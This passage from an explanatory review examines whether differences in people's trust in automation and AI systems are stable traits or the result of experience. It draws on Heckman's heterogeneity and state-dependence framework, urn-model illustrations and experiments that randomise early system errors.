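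Computer simulations can make the link between personality and trust look much firmer than it is. In *Personality Traits and Trust Recovery in Autonomous Recommendation Systems*, Finlay, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated how 1,000 users, each with one of five personality profiles, responded to an AI system's mistake. Ten rounds later, the emotionally stable users had regained 97.0% of their earlier trust and the sociable ones 87.9%. But the researchers had given each profile its own sensitivity to errors and speed of recovery, so these results follow from their assumptions and are not evidence about real people.

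### One session with one machine

A trust type is a stable trait only if people stay in it over time. The three experiments that found Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators each observed people for one session with one system. In a single session, an unlucky run of errors, boredom or a misunderstanding of the rating scale could make someone look like an oscillator or a disbeliever. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, some people's responses had changed by the second session, after a break of only 30 seconds.

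Types may be even less stable when people use several machines. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Chung and Yang in which people judged one automated agent in the presence of another. Some people's trust in one agent spilled over to the other, and some judged each agent separately. A third group, smaller than the first, judged one agent by contrast with the other. The same person might therefore be classified as a disbeliever when the other agent is excellent and as a Bayesian decision maker when it is poor.

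## What evidence can separate lasting differences from effects of experience

Suppose the operator who switched off the pump controller reported distrusting it yesterday and reports the same today. She may be a distrustful person, and both ratings may reflect that. Or a fault yesterday may have made her distrust the controller and switch it off, and she has seen nothing since that could restore her trust. Her two ratings would be the same in either case, so a researcher who used them to assign her a "type" would assign the same one.

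### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists met this problem when studying employment. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) describes two possible reasons. Working may change people, for example by giving them skills, so that they now behave differently from otherwise identical people who did not work. Heckman calls this true state dependence. Alternatively, people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, called heterogeneity, that affect their chances of working in both years. Past work then appears to affect present work even if it does not, which Heckman calls spurious state dependence.

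The distinction matters for policy. A measure that briefly reduces unemployment will have lasting benefits if unemployment itself makes people less employable, but not if the same people would have lost their jobs again anyway. Similarly, suppose managers at the pasteurization plant required everyone to use the controller for a month. Under true state dependence, some operators who had avoided it would keep using it afterwards, but if their distrust were a fixed trait, they would switch it off as soon as they could.

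Researchers who studied accidents faced the same question earlier. A driver who has had two accidents may be accident-prone, or the first accident may have made the second more likely. Early researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by counting each person's accidents. According to Heckman, the statisticians Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman showed in 1951 that such counts cannot do this and that researchers need each person's history over time. Similarly, a survey of how much people trust a machine after a month cannot separate lasting differences from effects of experience.

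### Two populations with the same data

Heckman illustrates the problem with urns of red and black balls, and a variant of his example shows how hard the problem can be. In this variant, operators in two populations say every day whether they trust the controller. Each operator draws a ball from a private urn and answers yes if it is red and no if it is black.

In the trait population, each operator has an urn with its own fixed mix of colours and puts the ball back after each draw, so experience doesn't change the mix. The share of red balls is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across operators.

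In the feedback population, every operator starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the operator puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. An operator who trusts the controller uses it and sees it work, which makes trust more likely the next day. Distrust likewise makes further distrust more likely. Because the operators start out identical, their later differences come only from luck and feedback.

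The table counts how often an operator says yes in ten days, which gives a trust score from 0 to 10.

| | Trait population | Feedback population |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores for days 91 to 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Correlation between scores for days 1 to 10 and days 91 to 100 | .83 | .83 |
| Chance of trust on day 2 after trust on day 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of trust on day 2 after distrust on day 1 | 33% | 33% |

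The two populations match exactly because every possible sequence of answers has the same probability in both. In the feedback population, for example, the chance of "yes, yes, no" is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. In the trait population, an operator whose share of red balls is p gives those answers with probability p × p × (1 − p), which also averages 1/12 when p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. So a researcher could not determine which population the answers came from, even with a complete record of them.

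Individual histories are more informative about some other kinds of feedback. In Heckman's own version, a person adds a red ball only after drawing red, so red becomes more common over time, and a long enough history would show the change.

The two populations respond differently when researchers intervene or measure more directly. Suppose a day with a working controller always produces a yes and a day with a failing one always produces a no.

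| Test | Trait population | Feedback population |
|---|---|---|
| Controller works for five days for half the operators and fails for the rest: average chance of trust afterwards | 50% and 50% | 86% and 14% |
| Everyone must use a working controller for 90 days: standard deviation in the chance of trust afterwards | 0.29 | 0 |
| Each operator sees only what a partner's choices revealed: correlation between the partners' late scores | 0 | about .83 |
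| Operators start again with a new controller: correlation between scores for the two controllers | .83 | 0 |
| Researchers measure the chance of trust directly: standard deviation on day 1 and day 100 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0 and 0.29 |

Real people probably combine lasting differences with feedback, so an experiment would usually give a result between the two columns. For example, if everyone in the feedback population started with five balls of each colour instead of one, five good days would move the average chance of trust to 67%, and five bad days would move it to 33%.

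### How ordinary analyses go wrong

In the trait population, operators who trusted the controller yesterday are twice as likely to trust it today as those who did not, although what happened yesterday had no effect on anyone. Heckman shows that a statistical model that pools many people without giving each person their own baseline wrongly treats such lasting differences as effects of the past. In his data on married women's employment, models that accounted poorly for these differences greatly overstated the effect of past work on later work.

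Models of trust run the same risk. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present two equations, Lee and Moray's and Gao and Lee's, that calculate present trust partly from previous trust. If researchers fit such an equation to many people at once, some of the weight on previous trust may only reflect that some people always give higher ratings. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether people who disagree with an AI's prediction are more likely to accept it if they reported more trust after the previous problem. A positive correlation could mean that trust affects the next decision, or that some people are always more trusting and more willing to defer.

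Estimating a separate baseline for each person reduces this error but can introduce the opposite one. If each person gives ten ratings and one rating has no effect on the next, the estimated effect still averages about −0.1. This happens because a high rating raises that person's average, so their other ratings look low by comparison.

Errors in the data can also change how important lasting differences seem. In a 1999 study of women's employment, the economist Dean Hyslop found that lasting differences between women seemed much less important once he allowed for random influences that persist from one year to the next. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* later found that a fairly small number of errors in recording whether women had jobs was enough to overturn his conclusions. People's trust ratings are probably less accurate than their reports of whether they had a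 job.

Lasting differences don't have to be permanent. In another of Heckman's urn schemes, someone replaces part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. No draw affects the next, but past draws still help to predict future ones, less and less as time passes. Similarly, someone who is exhausted for two weeks might give low trust ratings throughout, without one rating causing another. Heckman found that unmeasured differences between married women faded in this way, while work experience tended to widen the gaps. Past employment had a substantial effect on women beyond their childbearing years but only a weak one on younger women.

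Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, notes that differences between individuals may arise partly from path dependence, meaning that earlier events set them on different courses. Liu and colleagues found that people who reported good experiences with advanced vehicle automation were likely to start with more trust in the simulated car. This difference looks like a trait within a study of that car, but it may be an effect of the drivers' earlier experience.

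### Propensity scores and unexplained variance

Trust propensity can correlate strongly with final trust even when experience causes part of the difference between people. In the earlier example of people who check a machine's outputs, their minimum checking rates differed by 20 percentage points, but their final rates differed by 40 because those who checked less also found fewer errors. A questionnaire that measured those minimums perfectly would correlate perfectly with final checking, even though half of the final gap came from feedback.

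A weak correlation between questionnaire scores and trust ratings is also weak evidence for feedback. Suppose a trait completely determines each person's lasting level of trust, so experience contributes nothing to the differences between people. If random inconsistency makes up 35% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 30% of the variance in the trust ratings, the expected correlation is only .67, which leaves 54% of the variance in ratings unexplained. If the questionnaire instead measures a related trait that correlates at .5 with the one that determines trust, the expected correlation falls to .34 and the unexplained share rises to 89%.

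Subtracting the share explained by propensity from 100% therefore does not give the share due to experience. Merritt and Ilgen's 52% for perceptions of a machine and the random noise in Gao and Lee's model do not give that share either, because both may include the effects of unmeasured traits.

### Variation within and between people

When researchers have several ratings from each person, they often use a multilevel model, which estimates how much people's averages differ and how much each person's ratings vary around their own average. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between people:

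share between people = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

If people's underlying averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and their ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 point, differences between people account for 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of the variance in ratings.

Few published studies seem to report what share of the variance in trust in automation lies between people. The clearest figure is the 57% that Gibson and colleagues found among students who lent money to a robot or a human partner. Ranes and colleagues report a variance of 105 between their 17 aviators on a trust checklist (a standard deviation of about 10 points), but they don't report the variance within each aviator, which is needed to calculate the share.

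Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, studied 56 students at an Italian university. The students watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about each, and then inspected an answer that they were told came from an AI. Each time, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

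After accounting for each student's trust and the type of display they saw, this model estimated the variance between students at 19.08. Models of this kind fix the variance within people at 3.29, so about 85% of the remaining variation was between students. This figure describes intended delegation, not trust. The students did all seven tasks in about 15 minutes, so they had little time to change.

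Chiatti and colleagues separated each student's average trust from changes around that average. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Stable personality differences cannot explain this link, because each student is compared with themselves. But the link does not prove that trust caused the choice, since a convincing answer could have increased both trust and delegation.

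The odds of stronger delegation also rose by 22% with each task, even at the same level of trust, so they roughly tripled between the first task and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues did not design the study to find out why. The students may have been learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired, and some saw the videos in a fixed order.

A large share of variance between people does not by itself support the trait account. In both urn populations, one third of the variance in daily answers lies between people, although the operators in one population began exactly alike. Once feedback has made someone stop using a machine for good, their steady distrust counts as a difference between people, even though experience produced it. Variation within people is just as ambiguous, because it includes moods and careless answers as well as real responses to the machine.

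### Randomising early experience

Researchers can separate lasting differences from effects of experience by randomly assigning some people a bad start with the system. Random assignment makes the groups' traits similar on average, so a later difference between the groups must come from what they experienced. To show that a bad start has a lasting effect, researchers must then make the system behave identically for everyone for long enough that trust could recover.

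Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to helpful or unhelpful AI assistants, so differences in character can't explain why people who learned the correct answers followed the helpful assistants more than the unhelpful ones. But because the assistants differed in accuracy, the experiment shows only that people respond to evidence. It doesn't show that chance can cause lasting differences in trust between people who use the same system.

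Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated image classifier. Everyone saw 19 right labels and 21 wrong ones, but some people saw all the right ones first and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five pictures. The 111 people in the analysis included novices and people with at least a year of university courses in entomology.

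The order made no significant difference to the novices, who had fairly high trust in the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Among the people with training, those who saw the errors first had much lower average trust over the session. In written comments, 11 of these 27 people expressed strong distrust, and only eight said that their trust had increased as the labels improved. One wrote that the classifier got better towards the end, but that they already distrusted its outputs by then.

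The difference in average trust is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could arise even if both groups ended with the same trust. If people's trust equalled the share of labels that had been right so far, their eight ratings would average 80% when the right labels came first and 17% when the wrong ones did, but both groups would finish at 47.5%. The answers people gave at the end are more informative. Among trained people, those who had seen the errors first gave significantly lower estimates of the classifier's accuracy, although everyone had seen the same 40 labels. However, the effect of order on the final trust questionnaire just missed significance (p = .055).

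The lower estimates are hard to explain if people give most weight to recent outcomes, because the group that saw the errors first had just seen 19 correct labels in a row. The early errors seem to have affected how these people interpreted the later evidence. The effect also depended on the person, since the same early errors had no detectable effect on novices, who often could not tell that a label was wrong.

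Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave 42 students a more extreme first experience of an automated car. The students watched videos of the car dealing with hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half first saw ten failures, and the other half saw ten successes. Everyone then saw 20 more videos in which the car was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Each student did this three times, two days apart, with a different accuracy each time.

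After the first ten videos, average trust on a seven-point scale was about 1.7 in the group that had seen failures and 5.3 in the group that had seen successes. This gap closed quickly. Students who had seen failures adjusted after about four more videos, and those who had seen successes adjusted after about two. Over the 20 later videos, trust depended strongly on the car's accuracy but did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .344).

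That is good evidence that trust converges when people see every outcome, but the trust score averaged six questions, including some about risk and the car's performance. On the question that asked only whether students trusted the automation in that situation, the two groups still differed significantly (p = .045).

The students' decisions also remained different. In each video, before seeing what the car did, they said whether they wanted to take over. Afterward, they said whether they would change that decision. Students who had started with failures more often said they would change their decisions (p = .003), and their first choices matched the car's actual performance less often (p = .006). Neither measure varied with the car's accuracy, so they may not have captured reliance well. By the end of the third session, one group had also seen 41 failures in 90 videos and the other had seen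 11, so some lasting caution would be reasonable.

Smaller chance differences in experience may have no lasting effect. When Freel and colleagues varied the position of a single error, they found no significant difference between people who saw it first and people who saw none. However, each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, too few to detect a modest effect. One participant said the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". By contrast, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors reduce trust more than later ones, even if the AI is accurate afterwards, but it gives no figures. The study of rising and falling reliability cannot show whether early errors have a lasting effect, because its researchers did not randomise the starting level.

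Randomised early failures can affect later trust only if people notice them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) was an experiment on recommendations from an AI whose workings people could not see. It gave participants no feedback and found no learning over time in the group as a whole. The paper suggests that future studies could give people feedback about the AI's accuracy, or about both the AI's recommendations and their own judgements. Comparing those conditions would show whether trust changes because people learn about the AI or because they learn about their own judgement.

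### Deciding who uses the machine and what they see

The experiment by Ayoub and colleagues could not produce lock-out, because the students had to watch every video whether or not they trusted the car. To test for lock-out, researchers could randomly assign people either to use a machine for a fixed period or to decide for themselves whether to use it, then let everyone choose. If lock-out is common, trust should vary less among the people who had to use the machine, and they should still use it more than the other group once they are free to stop. If fixed traits are responsible, the two groups should soon look alike.

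In the illustration based on Gao and Lee's equations, the locked-out user has a trust of 0.50 in a machine that now merits 0.80. One step of compulsory use raises that trust to about 0.58. This is above the 0.50 at which the user turns the machine off, so the user leaves it on and their trust eventually reaches 0.80. A short trial period could therefore permanently affect someone who is locked out, but not someone whose own character sets their level of trust.

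No experiment described so far makes this comparison. Drzakowski ran a voluntary and a compulsory version of the luggage task, but not to compare how widely trust varied among participants in each. Indiana University reports that people who could adjust how much they relied on an AI's recommendations were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. If that holds generally, an experiment on forced use would need to account for possible resentment at having no choice.

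Yoked exposure can separate what people see from how they react to it. One person decides when to use the system, and a partner sees exactly the successes and failures that those decisions reveal. Partners should end up with much more similar levels of trust than people who were not paired if exposure determines trust, but not if stable traits do. The partner might pay less attention than the person making the decisions, so researchers would also have to check that both noticed the same errors.

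The closest published designs show everyone the same events. *Remotely Seeing Is Believing* (2025) describes an online laboratory where groups watch the same video clips of a machine at work, but participants can see one another's reactions as they watch, so they may influence each other. Gibson and colleagues did the same with a recorded performance. Neither design can show how much more people would have diverged if their own choices had determined what they saw. Yoking would show this, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried it with trust in automation.

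### Several machines and longer periods

If distrust is a lasting trait, someone who distrusts one machine should tend to distrust the next. Many studies already have the data to test this. Ayoub and colleagues and Ranes and colleagues, for example, observed the same people with automation at different levels of reliability. But their published analyses mainly concern averages and the effects of particular conditions, not whether the people who trusted the automation most at one level of reliability also trusted it most at another.

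Even a strong correlation between people's trust in one machine and their trust in another might not reflect a lasting trait, because expectations can carry over. Biswas and colleagues found such carryover when people moved from one task to the next. A person might distrust both machines because the first one failed, without having been distrustful to begin with. Researchers can check for this by randomly varying how well the first machine works. If its failures lower trust in the second machine, experience has carried over.

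Longer studies would show whether differences in trust between people shrink or grow over time. Growing differences would not by themselves prove feedback, because in the Beta model they also grow when people weigh failures differently. Shrinking differences can also mislead if ratings are reaching the top of the scale.

One experiment could combine several of these tests. Researchers would randomly give people a good or bad first week with a machine, then let them use it freely for several months while it worked equally well for everyone. Any gap in trust that remained between the two groups would measure the lasting effect of early experience. Everyone would then watch the same recorded performance of an unfamiliar machine. If the people in each group who trusted the first machine more also trusted the new one more, differences in what they saw of the new machine could not explain why.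 To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3 between trust in the two machines, the researchers would need about 85 people, more than many of the experiments on trust over time have had.
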